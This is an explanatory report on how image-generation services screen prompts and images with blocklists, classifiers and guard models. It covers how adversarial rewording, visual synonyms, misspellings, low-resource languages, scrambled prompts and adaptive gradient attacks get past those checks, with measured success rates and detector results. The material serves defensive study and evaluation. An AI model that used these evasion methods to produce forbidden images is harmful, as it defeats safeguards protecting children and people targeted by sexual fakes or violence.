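# Prompt classifiers for image generators and their robustness to adversarial perturbation

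## What an image generator checks before it makes an image

An image generator is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most people use one through an online service such as ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images per week with the company's products. The companies that run these services forbid some images, such as sexual images of children, sexual fakes of real people and instructions for making weapons, and they enforce these rules largely with automated checks. An input check is any test that a service applies to the user's request before it generates an image. The request is everything the user submits, which includes text and, when editing, one or more images. An output check is a test of the finished image before the user sees it.

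The simplest input check is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that cause the service to refuse a request. A prompt classifier is a model trained on examples to score requests as allowed or disallowed under a policy. It can recognise wordings that are not on a list, but it also makes mistakes, which people can deliberately search for. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's classification while a person still sees the same content. A classifier is robust to the extent that its classifications stay the same under such changes.

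### From text to picture

An image generator computes with numbers, so a component called an encoder first turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained so that prompts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For example, a good encoder gives "a puppy asleep on a sofa" and "a young dog napping on a couch" nearby embeddings, even though the two prompts share few words.

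Image generators commonly make a picture in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, with the embedding guiding every step. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces it has already made, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used diffusion. Its successor, 4o image generation, released in March 2025, is autoregressive and built into the chat model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it learned which pictures go with which words and how pictures relate to one another. Generation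 is partly random, so one prompt usually gives a different picture on each run.

To edit a picture, the user uploads it along with the text. An encoder turns the pixels into numbers too, and the generator works from both. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) gave OpenAI's model a line chart and the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model returned the chart with a cartoon raccoon in a lab coat sitting in front of it.

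Predicting the result of an edit request can require both the text and the uploaded image, including when the request breaks the rules. "Put this man in handcuffs" is an ordinary instruction if the upload is a still from an amateur play, but a way to smear someone if the upload is a photograph of a neighbour. A check that reads only the text gets the same simple words in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

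### The checks in order

A service that uses every common kind of check has six stages: refusal by the chat model, a check of the text, a check of the uploaded image, a joint check of both, generation, and a check of the output. OpenAI calls its layers of checks a safety stack, and its system cards describe how it works and how it has changed.

In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, which can call the image generator as a tool or decline to do so. OpenAI described this ability to decline in 2025 as the first line of defence, and it relies on the same safety training that makes the model refuse requests for harmful text. If the model makes the call, text classifiers check the prompt, and the tool produces nothing if they flag it.

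Uploaded images go through their own checks. One is hash matching, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint of the upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. OpenAI does this with Safer, a product of the child-safety organisation Thorn. The company rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the account. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that hash matching can only find material somebody has already identified, so services pair it with a classifier that estimates whether a new image is of the same kind. Services may also check uploads for legal content that they do not want to edit. When 4o image generation launched, OpenAI refused to edit realistic pictures of children, and it built a classifier that sorted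 every upload as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child was supposed to be labelled "child".

The 2025 stack ran classifiers for child sexual abuse material on the finished image, along with what OpenAI called a safety-focused reasoning monitor. The monitor was a multimodal model (one that takes in both text and images) specially trained to reason about the company's content policies.

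A year later OpenAI was also using a model of this type to check inputs. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), upstream safety classifiers check whether a request violates policy before it reaches the image model. Downstream, a multimodal "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and later the picture that comes out. The same model applies a separate policy on biological risks, because a bioweapons expert had found a few of the generator's test images accurate enough to potentially help a novice.

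Images 2.5 followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the upstream part as "LLM-based policy checks", meaning checks by a large language model, and its list of layers has a new entry, a combined analysis of input images and prompts to catch malicious edits. It is hard to tell how new this analysis was, since the April monitor already received both text and images. OpenAI has shifted work from separate text and image classifiers to guard models, which are language or vision-language models that act as safety classifiers for another model. Neither of these two cards gives the size of the checking models or the threshold for refusal. Images 2.6 came out in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it too.

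A block looks much the same to the user at whatever stage it happens. Developers who send requests through OpenAI's API get an error. In the forum post *API Issue*, one developer quoted a message that begins "Your request was rejected by the safety system" and complained that ChatGPT always accepted the requests the API was refusing. This is only one user's report, but two routes to the same generator can have different checks, so the results of testing one route may not apply to the other.

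### The pipeline as a rule

A few symbols make the order of events exact. Let x be the request and G the generator, so that G(x) is the image it makes from x. Let F be the input check, with F(x) = 1 if it finds the request disallowed and F(x) = 0 if it finds it allowed. Let H be the output check, which gives 1 or 0 for an image in the same way. The service then follows this rule:

- If F(x) = 1, it blocks the request and makes no image.
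- Otherwise, if H(G(x)) = 1, it makes the image but blocks it before the user sees it.
- Otherwise it shows G(x).

F is usually several tests bundled together. If t is the text of the request and v the uploaded image, then

F(x) = max { F_chat(x), F_text(t), F_image(v), F_joint(t, v) }

which means that one alarm is enough to block. It follows that an extra test in the bundle, with everything else left alone, can never let through a request that the service blocked before. It can only block more, and some of what it adds may be requests that the policy permits. Refusing those is called over-refusal. OpenAI saw both effects in 2025 when it compared its system with and without refusals by the chat model: the refusals led to fewer violating images and to more refusals of permitted requests.

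Under this rule, an attacker who wants a forbidden picture must find a request for which F(x) = 0, H(G(x)) = 0, and G(x) actually shows the forbidden thing. A change that gets a request past F may also change what the generator draws, so that the picture no longer shows what the attacker wanted. An experiment that measures only how often altered requests get past a prompt classifier will therefore tend to overstate how often those requests would succeed against a whole service.

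G also affects whether a disallowed request produces a harmful image. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image, and OpenAI trained the model in this mode to turn disallowed requests into harmless pictures. Such a request can pass F and leave H with nothing to block.

### How to measure a check

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, that rises with the model's estimate of how likely the request is to violate the policy. The operator picks a threshold, and F(x) = 1 whenever the score reaches it. How well the check works depends on both the score and the threshold. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of which violate its policy.

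| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the check catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violating, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. So a check with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate is wrong in more than two thirds of its refusals, because permitted requests are much more common than violating ones.

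Precision depends heavily on that mixture. If the same classifier, at the same threshold, received 5,000 violating and 5,000 permitted requests, it would flag 4,500 of the former and 100 of the latter, and its precision would be about 98%. Figures from test sets therefore need careful reading, because test sets often contain far more violations than real traffic does. OpenAI tested both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 on prompts it had designed to produce violating images, and warned both times that the results do not reflect ordinary use. The false positive rate does not depend on the proportion of violations, but the number of wrongly refused requests grows with the size of the service. If each of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's users make in a week came from a separate request, a false positive rate of 2% would mean roughly 80 million wrongly refused requests every week.

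Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted requests. Whether missed violations or false alarms are worse depends on the harm. OpenAI tuned its 2025 classifier for people in uploaded images to count doubtful cases as children. In a test set, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. OpenAI expected some mistakes, such as labelling younger-looking adults as children. That seems a sensible trade for a service whose main aim is to avoid editing pictures of children.

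An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images and published its error rates. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that its main signal caught about 61% of the violating images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They argue that organisations need published precision and recall to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. They add that other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures and may well have similar gaps.

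### Attackers and the perturbation budget

All of these measures describe performance on a fixed set of requests, not on requests that somebody alters until they pass. For altered requests, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the altered input gets the verdict the attacker wanted. The figure means little unless researchers also state what the attacker knew and how much they were allowed to change.

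A white-box attacker can see the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate whether making each pixel of an image slightly brighter or darker would lower the classifier's score. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has two main options. In a query-based attack, they submit many variants and keep those that move closer to the verdict they want, which is much easier if the service returns scores rather than only yes or no. In a transfer attack, they work out the perturbation on a model they control, called the surrogate, and then send the result to the target, perhaps only once. Any of these attacks is adaptive if the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence it faces.

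An ordinary ChatGPT user has only black-box access. Long searches also risk account suspension, at least for some subjects. OpenAI reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts in which it finds a continuing pattern. A transfer attack leaves far less evidence because most of the work happens on the attacker's own computer.

For images, researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A typical digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each of these numbers move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. If δ stands for the whole set of changes, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition is

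max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

where i runs over every colour value in the picture. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) could become (128, 56, 203), for instance, but not (130, 64, 200). On a photograph such a change is usually hard to notice, though it can show up as faint grain in a clear sky.

The budget limits how far each value may move, but the attacker may change every value at once, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million of them. The limit is a convention for comparing experiments, and real users do not have to follow it. Someone who uploads a picture for editing can alter it as much as they like, provided the generator still returns what they want.

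Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 (about 3%) limit on changes to pixel values, because characters are discrete. Researchers instead count the characters or words an attacker has changed, or judge whether the prompt would still mean the same thing to a reader.

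## Why word lists and ordinary text classifiers are not enough

### How a blocklist works

A blocklist check first cleans up the prompt, usually by lowercasing it and removing punctuation, and then searches it for each entry on the list. For a request with text t, F_list(t) = 1 if t contains at least one entry and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no computing power. An operator can add an entry within minutes of learning about a problem and can tell the user exactly which word caused a refusal.

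Suppose a service tries to block gory pictures by putting "blood", "wound" and "stab" on a list of banned words. The check will refuse "a soldier covered in blood", as intended, but also "a blood orange on a blue plate" and "a scarf wound around a snowman". If the software searches for strings of letters rather than whole words, "stab" will also block "a pony in a stable". But "a soldier lying in a dark red puddle" will pass because it contains none of the listed words. Misspellings that the generator can still interpret will also pass, as will the Spanish word "sangre".

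Longer lists miss fewer violations but cause more false alarms. An entry has the same effect wherever it occurs, but whether a request breaks the policy depends on the surrounding words. An operator who adds "red" and "puddle" will refuse pictures of children in red boots on a rainy day. A list with both German and English entries could refuse every request for a picture of a birthday gift, because "Gift" is the German word for poison. Listing combinations of words is more precise, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, and most requests contain more than two words.

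### Blocklists at DALL·E 2 and Midjourney

In May 2022, a month after it began previewing its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI announced that it had improved the service's text filters (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) inferred the design of those filters by timing the service's responses, since a request that fails an early check comes back sooner than one that fails after generation. They concluded that DALL·E 2 used a blocklist and also checked how similar a prompt was to known sensitive content.

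Midjourney, another popular generator, also had a list of banned words. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the service refused prompts containing words such as "placenta", "uterine" and "cervix" as a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. It sometimes also locked users out for a while.

The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that two image generators refused a reporter's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney accepted "stethoscope" but not "speculum", which is also a basic medical instrument. Its word list also blocked "gynecological exam", a legitimate medical request, but allowed the British spelling, "gynaecological exam", and Midjourney returned disturbing pictures with nudity and injuries that the reporter hadn't asked for.

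Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies restricted prompts because this was the cheapest and quickest option, and that the restrictions produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing "much smarter" algorithms that would not rely on banned words.

### What a trained classifier changes

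Developers train a text classifier by adjusting its weights until its scores fit a set of labelled prompts. The effect of each word on the score depends on the words around it, so a good classifier can give a low score to a prompt for a blood orange and a high score to a prompt for a blood-covered soldier.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists both text classifiers, such as the company's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm, and blocklists in a variety of categories. Keeping both makes sense because a blocklist can quickly stop requests for particular people. But in a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images showed public figures, and the early model sometimes drew one whom the user had not named. Checking the prompt for names cannot catch those cases. OpenAI added more names to its blocklist and an output classifier to the system.

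Testers of the early model also found what OpenAI called visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like forbidden content, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood". Flagging every such phrase would be a poor solution, since most people who write "red liquid" probably want a picture of juice or a flask. OpenAI described visual synonyms as a weakness of input classifiers and a reason to use several layers of checks.

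OpenAI had the opposite problem when it trained its output classifier for sexual images. To save labour, it first labelled each image according to whether a text classifier had flagged the prompt, but flagged prompts could produce safe images. It then corrected the labels with a tool that examined the images. On one test set, this reduced the output classifier's false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall barely changed.

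Training data also limits how well a classifier works in languages other than English. English accounts for about 45.5% of the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training, and Hawaiian for 0.0005%. Villa and colleagues sent 84 adversarial prompts in languages with little digital text to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2 accepted 58 of them, and DALL·E 3 accepted 55, even though it had a language model to interpret them. An accepted prompt does not always give a harmful image, particularly in DALL·E 3, where the language model rewrites prompts and can soften them.

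### Average and worst case

Recall on a test set is an average, which is a reasonable measure for users who write one prompt and accept the result. An attacker can choose the wording, so they need only one version that passes the check and still produces the picture they want.

For a violating request x, let A(x) be the set of wordings from which the generator would make essentially the same picture. Average recall is the share of violating requests for which F(x) = 1. Worst-case recall is the share for which F(x′) = 1 for every x′ in A(x). Worst-case recall can't be higher than average recall, because A(x) includes x, but it can be much lower. Suppose there are 100 forbidden pictures with 50 wordings each, and the classifier misses exactly one wording of each picture. It catches 4,900 of the 5,000 requests, so its average recall is 98%, but its worst-case recall is 0% because every A(x)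 contains a wording it misses.

Researchers can't measure worst-case recall for text directly because they can't list every wording in A(x). Instead, they search for wordings that pass the classifier and report how often they find one. A successful search puts an upper bound on worst-case recall, but a failed one proves much less because a better search might succeed. For the same reason, retraining a classifier on the wordings one attacker found will probably stop that attacker but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the remaining wordings.

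### Why the check and the generator disagree

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute such wordings to a structural mismatch between the filter, which checks the input text, and the image generator. They call this the filter-generator discrepancy. Both receive the same prompt, but the filter has to reduce it to a verdict, while the generator has to turn it into detailed guidance for a picture. The filter is therefore not trained to preserve details that do not affect its verdict. The two also typically have different encoders, which divide words into pieces differently, so a change to the prompt can alter one embedding a great deal and the other very little.

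Let r_F(x, c) stand for how recognisable a visual concept c is to the filter in the prompt x, and r_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. A change from x to x′ exploits the discrepancy if

r_F(x′, c) is much smaller than r_F(x, c), while r_G(x′, c) ≈ r_G(x, c).

Midjourney's trouble with British spelling is an example. The extra letter kept the list from matching the word, but the generator could still draw a medical examination. Villa and colleagues found a subtler case in DALL·E 3, where the language model that rewrote prompts and the encoder that guided the image generator sometimes interpreted the same sentence differently.

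To measure how much the discrepancy matters, Li and colleagues built six test systems by combining two text filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models whose weights anyone can download. The filters were DistilBert-NSFW, a small text classifier, and ShieldGemma, a guard model built on a large language model. They altered 150 unsafe prompts without sending any trial versions to the test systems, then generated four images from each. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic image judge flagged at least one of the four. The success rate averaged 29.2% across the six systems with MHSC as the judge and 33.3% with Q16.

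A model that takes whole sentences into account helps, but only partly. ShieldGemma, the larger filter, let through 49% of the altered prompts, compared with about 75% for DistilBert-NSFW.

Prompts that passed the filter often failed to produce a forbidden picture. An older attack that Li and colleagues ran for comparison got 59% of its prompts past ShieldGemma, but it produced a flagged image for at most 17.3% of them on any of the three generators. The attack disguised the forbidden concept so thoroughly that the generator often did not depict it either. A defender could try to exploit this by making the classifier and the generator respond to the same features of a prompt, for instance by building the classifier on the generator's own encoder.

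### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first wording fails can try another. Suppose the service catches each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the others. The service catches all n attempts with probability dⁿ, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − dⁿ

With d = 0.95 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

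| Chance of catching each attempt | At least one pass in 20 attempts | At least one pass in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 9.5% | 693 |

Reducing the miss rate from 5% to 1% means an attacker needs about five times as many attempts, on average, to get a prompt through. That could deter attackers if each attempt costs money or risks an account suspension, but it will not stop someone who can make hundreds of attempts at little expense or risk.

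Real attempts are correlated, so the formula overstates how often attackers succeed. Most classifiers always return the same result for the same prompt, so resubmitting a blocked prompt doesn't help, and slightly different versions of a prompt tend to fail together. Suppose half of all attackers have an idea that the service always catches, and the other half have one that it catches 90% of the time. The average catch rate is 95%, as in the first row of the table, but only the second half can ever succeed. The share of all attackers who succeed within 20 attempts is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44% instead of 64%.

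Li and colleagues' results show how strong this dependence can be. Their average success rate, measured with MHSC, was 23.6% with one image per prompt. With four images it rose only to 29.2%, whereas four independent chances would have given 1 − 0.764⁴, or about 66%. Part of the gap arises because the filter passes or blocks a prompt once for all four images, but even allowing for this, independent chances would have given about 53%. Apparently, some prompts that passed the filter produced a harmful picture nearly every time while others almost never did.

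Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who uses earlier results to choose the next attempt gradually lowers d, so the formula can also be too optimistic for the defender. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that learns this way on DALL·E 3. Human reviewers confirmed violations from 5.2% of its prompts while it was searching for good strategies, and from 13.3% once it had settled on the best ones it had found.

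For a single attacker, the balance between these effects depends on how much the service reveals and how soon it suspends accounts. A popular service also faces many people with different ideas, whose attempts are closer to independent than repeated attempts by one person. If someone shares a wording that works, d is close to zero for everyone who copies it until the operator responds.

### Success rates on commercial services

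Published success rates for attacks on commercial generators vary widely. Villa and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt, a program that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023 to reword blocked prompts automatically, got past DALL·E 2's filters 57.15% of the time. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026), Mustafa, Ye and colleagues reworded prompts by hand and measured success rates between 49% and 74% on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Kharlapenko and colleagues, from the company White Circle, tried to obtain nude images with their program and measured human-confirmed success rates of 13.3% on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

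Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers decide whether an attack succeeded. The White Circle team had people label about 1,300 images and counted only explicit violations, not borderline images, as successes. They compared these labels with the verdicts of automatic judges used in earlier studies. For nudity in DALL·E 3 images, human reviewers considered only 27% of the images Q16 flagged to be violations, and Q16 missed 43% of the violations the reviewers found. Of the images flagged by NudeNet, another popular detector, 67% were violations, but it caught only 8% of all violations.

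Such errors can make an attack look far stronger than it is, especially if the attacking program is trained with the same judge, because the program may get better at exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of producing forbidden pictures. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran one earlier method, its success rate was 73.3% of prompts under its own judge but 6.7% under a judge they had calibrated against human labels.

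These findings also cast doubt on some of the other numbers in this section. Mustafa and colleagues relied on automatic checkers and their own inspection, and the 74.47% in their abstract comes from an old version of Stable Diffusion, not a current commercial service. Li and colleagues also tried their altered prompts on GPT-Image-2, where the same attack had a success rate of 26.7% when measured with MHSC and 40.0% with Q16. The White Circle team labelled the images themselves and agreed only moderately about which ones were explicit, but their figures are still the most credible of these because people checked each success.

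In the White Circle tests on DALL·E 3, SneakyPrompt's human-confirmed success rate was 0%, while the team's own program reached 13.3%. A test against known attacks would therefore have given DALL·E 3 a perfect score but missed its worst-case performance, because a new attack could still get through. New attacks need not be sophisticated. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a simple prompt that, according to researchers at the security company Mindgard, made Grok generate sexual and violent pictures without explicitly requesting them. The same trick had already worked on ChatGPT.

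Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated higher success rates on GPT-Image-2 for graphic violence (19.1%) and hateful or dehumanising images (31.0%) than for nudity (3.3%). The estimates for violence and hate are less certain because human reviewers agreed less often about what counted as a violation. For example, whether a picture is violent can depend on whether the viewer thinks a red liquid is blood.

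## Classifiers that read the prompt as the generator does

A defender can reduce the mismatch between the filter and the generator by building the classifier on the generator's own encoder, so that it classifies the same embedding that guides the image. A scrambled string of letters may pass an ordinary text filter, but if it makes the generator produce a forbidden image, its embedding must encode the forbidden meaning in some form.

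### Judging the embedding

Let E(x) be the embedding that the generator's encoder computes from a prompt x, and let D be the rest of the generator. Leaving randomness aside, G(x) = D(E(x)). An ordinary classifier has its own encoder E_F and a scoring step f, so F(x) = f(E_F(x)). The classifiers in this section use the generator's encoder instead:

F(x) = f(E(x))

If an attacker finds a disguised prompt x′ with the same embedding as a plainly worded violating prompt x, so that E(x′) = E(x), the generator will draw the same thing from both. An ordinary classifier may still let x′ through, because E_F(x′) can be very different from E_F(x), but a classifier that shares the generator's encoder must classify both prompts the same way. To get past it, the attacker needs an embedding that f scores as safe and from which D still draws the forbidden picture. This is possible because f and D may respond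 to different features of the embedding.

Most experiments use Stable Diffusion. Several of its versions use the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the end of the text. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder produces a list of 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions. The generator uses all 77 lists, so a detector's designer must decide how to reduce them to one classification.

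### Four ways to read an embedding

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the idea of a blocklist but replaced words with concepts. The operator lists forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and CLIP's encoder computes embeddings for both the concepts and the prompt. A small trained layer then weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to each concept. In "a man gets murdered", for example, only the last word matters for "murder". The layer produces a vector h_c for each concept c and a vector h_x,c for the prompt as weighted for that concept. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if

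d(h_c, h_x,c) < γ for at least one concept c on the list

where d is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and γ is a threshold. An operator can add a concept without retraining anything.

To make training data, the team had a language model write unsafe prompts about each concept and then turn each one into a safe prompt with similar wording, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moved each concept's vector towards those of its unsafe prompts and away from those of the safe ones. The safe versions were essential. When the team left them out, the detector's AUC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random violating prompt a higher score than a random permitted one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

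Yang, Gao and colleagues' *GuardT2I* (NeurIPS 2024) uses a language model to translate the generator's embedding of a prompt back into words. The model was trained to reconstruct 10 million image captions from their embeddings. The captions came from an unfiltered collection, and training required no labels or attack examples. GuardT2I blocks a prompt if the translation contains any of 25 listed words or differs too much from what the user wrote. "A rose pattern with many different flowers" was reproduced almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.98. Scrambled attack prompts were translated into crude sexual sentences, with similarities of about 0.1 or less. A moderator can read the translation to see why the system blocked a prompt.

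The comparison detects disguised wording, not forbidden content itself. If a violating prompt uses ordinary words, a good translation will match it, and only the word list can stop it. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt for a fake news photo of Donald Trump in jail that passed with a similarity of 0.74. They suggest adding his name to the list, which brings back the problems of blocklists.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a prompt using only the embedding of its end-of-text marker. For every prompt in two test collections, this marker was the token that drew most on the others inside CLIP's encoder, so the embedding's 768 numbers work as a summary of the whole prompt. A three-layer neural network turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1, and SafeGuider treats a prompt as unsafe if the score is 0.5 or lower. The team trained the network on about 80% of a dataset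 containing 9,275 harmless image captions, 8,585 prompts that describe forbidden things indirectly and 2,000 scrambled prompts.

The detector HyPE does not need examples of violations to set its boundary. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, fitted it to harmless prompts only, and it flags whatever lies unusually far from them. It works in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This makes it well suited to representing hierarchies, which branch out in a similar way. HyPE measures the distance d(x) between a prompt's embedding and a fixed centre, and flags the prompt if d(x) is greater than a radius R. This radius is the only number it learns, by minimising

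½R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, d(xᵢ) − R)

over n harmless training prompts. The first term favours a small radius, while the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best radius, a share νR of the training prompts lies outside. The constant ν, which the team set to 0.0325, therefore controls how many false alarms the detector accepts in training.

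HyPE fits the shared-encoder idea only loosely. Its encoder, HySAC, is a separate model that Stable Diffusion does not normally use, although the team connected the two for one experiment. HySAC's developers had trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe images and texts, so harmful examples shaped the space in which HyPE works, even though HyPE's radius depends only on harmless ones.

### What the detectors caught

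The tests use two main kinds of violating prompt, reworded and scrambled. Reworded prompts are roughly ordinary language. The best-known collection, I2P, has about 4,700 prompts that people posted online. Scrambled prompts come from programs such as MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. They look like broken text, but the generator interprets them as forbidden descriptions. For harmless prompts, researchers often use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

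Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 145 concepts left out of its training, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. Its accuracy was 86.7% when the unsafe prompts named the concept, 82.4% when they used a synonym, and 81.9% when a program replaced the concept with scrambled text. A word list scored 89.5%, 48.2% and 49.4% on the same three tests. This is good evidence for sharing an encoder with the generator, but the scrambled-text test favoured Latent Guard because the program chose text that would leave the CLIP embedding nearly unchanged. None of these attacks targeted the detector itself.

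Latent Guard's accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1% on two collections from other researchers, after the team had retuned the threshold for each. Accuracy fell to 54.8% and 56.1%, little better than guessing, when the list contained only a tenth of the concepts. Latent Guard recognises new wordings of a listed concept, but someone has to think of the concept and list it first.

GuardT2I had an average AUC of 0.968 across six collections of attack prompts that it was not trained on. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the attack success rate averaged 11.7% over five collections, ranging from 3.2% for Ring-A-Bell's scrambled prompts to 26.4% for the sexual prompts in I2P. This gap is expected because the method works by detecting disguise. Catching 95% of the attacks would have required flagging 19% of harmless prompts on average, and 42% for P4D.

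SafeGuider's published results are the best of the four. On collections not used in its training, it missed 5.48% of I2P's sexual prompts, 2.78% of SneakyPrompt's, 0.46% of P4D's and 0.01% of Ring-A-Bell's. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless captions from the same source as its training data and 0.15% of COCO captions.

HyPE caught 93% of scrambled prompts that MMA-Diffusion had optimised against its own encoder and 99% of prompts in a large collection of sexual content. It did worse on subtler wording, catching 66% of I2P prompts and 67% of prompts in which SneakyPrompt had replaced the sensitive words. It flagged 1% of COCO captions.

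Such checks take little time compared with generating an image. Latent Guard needs about 1 millisecond to compare a prompt with 578 concepts, and about 35 milliseconds in the slowest setting its developers tried, with lists of up to 3,000 concepts. GuardT2I takes 59 milliseconds, against 17.8 seconds for an image from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and can run while the generator is working. Qi and colleagues' two figures for SafeGuider's classifier imply that it adds either 0.04 or 4 seconds to a 65-second generation. The lower figure is more plausible for such a small network. HyPE's decision is a single comparison, but a service with an ordinary CLIP encoder would have to run HySAC as well.

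### How the choice of harmless prompts affects false alarms

Two of the later teams also tested GuardT2I, with very different results.

| Team that ran the test | Harmless prompts that GuardT2I flagged | I2P prompts that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5% (set in advance) | 26% of sexual prompts |
| Qi and colleagues | 48% of COCO captions, 73% of captions from another collection | 25% of sexual prompts, 34% of others |
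| Maljkovic and colleagues | 23% of COCO captions | 74% |

The later teams were promoting rival detectors, and they may have used different thresholds. But some of the variation probably comes from the method. GuardT2I treats a prompt as suspicious if its language model cannot reproduce it, and this can happen with any unusual text. Yang and colleagues found that it flagged a harmless request for an image containing the words "malayalam" and "kavithakali". The similarity was 0.69, only slightly below that of the Trump prompt that passed. People who ask for pictures of less familiar places, foods or festivals could therefore be refused more often.

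Latent Guard also did worse when other researchers tested it. Maljkovic and colleagues found that it flagged 16% of COCO captions and caught 35% of I2P prompts.

The very low false positive rates of SafeGuider and HyPE come from tests on photo captions, which are easy to recognize as harmless. A caption describes an everyday scene in a plain sentence. People who use image generators often write lists of subjects, artists and lighting effects, and many I2P prompts look like this, so a classifier could separate captions from I2P prompts partly by style. Qi and colleagues included some harmless captions with alarming words, such as one about training medical students to treat gunshot wounds, but their false positive tests contained no ordinary prompts from users of image generators.

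HyPE's results show how much the choice matters. The SneakyPrompt collection pairs harmful prompts with safe ones of closely similar meaning. HyPE's recall on it was 93% and its precision 68%. With equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, these figures imply a false positive rate of

0.93 × (0.32 / 0.68) ≈ 44%

compared with 1% on COCO. On ViSU, the collection that supplied its training prompts, HyPE also had to tell apart closely matched pairs, and there its precision was 98%. It can evidently make fine distinctions on familiar material, but they do not carry over reliably to new material.

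### Attackers who can see the detector

Sharing an encoder also helps attackers if its weights are public, as CLIP's are. They can calculate exactly how each change to a prompt would move the embedding that both the detector and the generator use. If they also have the detector's weights, they can search for prompts that minimise a combined loss

(1 − α) L_gen + α L_det

where L_gen is small when the generator is likely to draw the forbidden picture, L_det is small when the detector passes the prompt, and α sets the balance between the two. The developers of GuardT2I and SafeGuider both ran an adaptive attack of this form, and HyPE's developers ran a similar one.

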